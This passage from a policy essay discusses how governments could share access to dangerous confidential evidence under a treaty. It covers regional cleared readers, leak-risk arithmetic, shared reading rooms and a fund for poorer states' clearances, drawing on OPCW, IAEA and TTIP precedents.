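Regional representatives would reduce the number of readers. If each of five regions appointed three cleared experts, 15 people could examine the most dangerous material on behalf of every member. If each reader had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak would be about 1.5% a year. The experts could also start work within days, because the host would have cleared them in advance.

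The OPCW and the IAEA already rotate elected seats on their governing bodies, though mainly to share votes rather than evidence. Rotation can be slow. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that in November OPCW members approved five African countries for Executive Council terms beginning in May 2027. Three of the five, Angola, Cameroon and Morocco, kept their seats, while Tanzania and Tunisia replaced Sudan and Rwanda.

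Sudan is losing its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council while the Council examines allegations that Sudan's army used chemical weapons. Sudan can still read and answer the correspondence on the allegations, because the OPCW has shared all of it with every member state. Losing the seat would be a serious problem if it were Sudan's only way to see the papers.

A shared regional reader also has to serve governments that distrust one another. India and Pakistan belong to the same OPCW group, and neither would easily accept the other's expert as its reader. With three readers per region, each state could choose the one it trusts most, or one from another region. Each reader should have to give the same report to every state they represent, so that their own government does not learn more than its neighbours.

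### One room for many governments

A reading facility run by a treaty body would spare small states the cost of building their own. Visitors would read the dangerous layers on the facility's computers and leave without copies. The holder would need one security agreement with the treaty body instead of a separate one with every government.

European governments tried something similar during negotiations on TTIP, a trade agreement with the United States. National parliamentarians could read the confidential drafts in guarded rooms, without phones or cameras. In May 2016 Greenpeace published 248 pages of the drafts. The leak shows that reading rooms cannot protect a text that also circulates elsewhere. It does not prove that the rooms themselves failed, because the public does not know who supplied the drafts.

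Concentrating the evidence in a shared facility has a similar drawback, because a successful break-in could expose every file there. The treaty body could limit the damage by storing each file only during its review and leaving working attacks on the developer's own computers, for reviewers to view on a screen in the facility.

Queues are the main source of delay. If 190 governments each wanted two days with a file and the room had ten desks, the last reader would finish after 38 working days. Five regional rooms of the same size would reduce this to about eight days, but all five buildings would need guarding. Most governments would not need to read every file, especially if they already had the scores, so the real queue would probably be shorter.

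### Paying for clearances

A common fund could pay for poorer states' background checks, training and travel to the reading room. This would add readers, and therefore some risk, but if each had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, 20 more would raise the yearly chance of a leak by at most about two percentage points. The first clearances might take months, but after that a poorer state could send its reader as quickly as a richer one.

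The closest precedents are in technical training rather than security clearance. The test-ban organisation gives some developing countries computers and training for their data centres, and the OPCW helps laboratories prepare for its examinations. In 2026 it offered courses for African laboratories in Pretoria and for Latin American laboratories in Madrid.

Donors helped Algeria's laboratory reach the standard, but one bad result was probably enough to remove it. A country could similarly lose its access to confidential evidence, because clearances expire and a trained reader may leave for a better-paid job at an AI company. The fund should therefore cover renewals and at least two readers per country. The money should come from the treaty's regular budget, because a developer state that paid for the clearances itself could stop paying for a reader whose questions it disliked.
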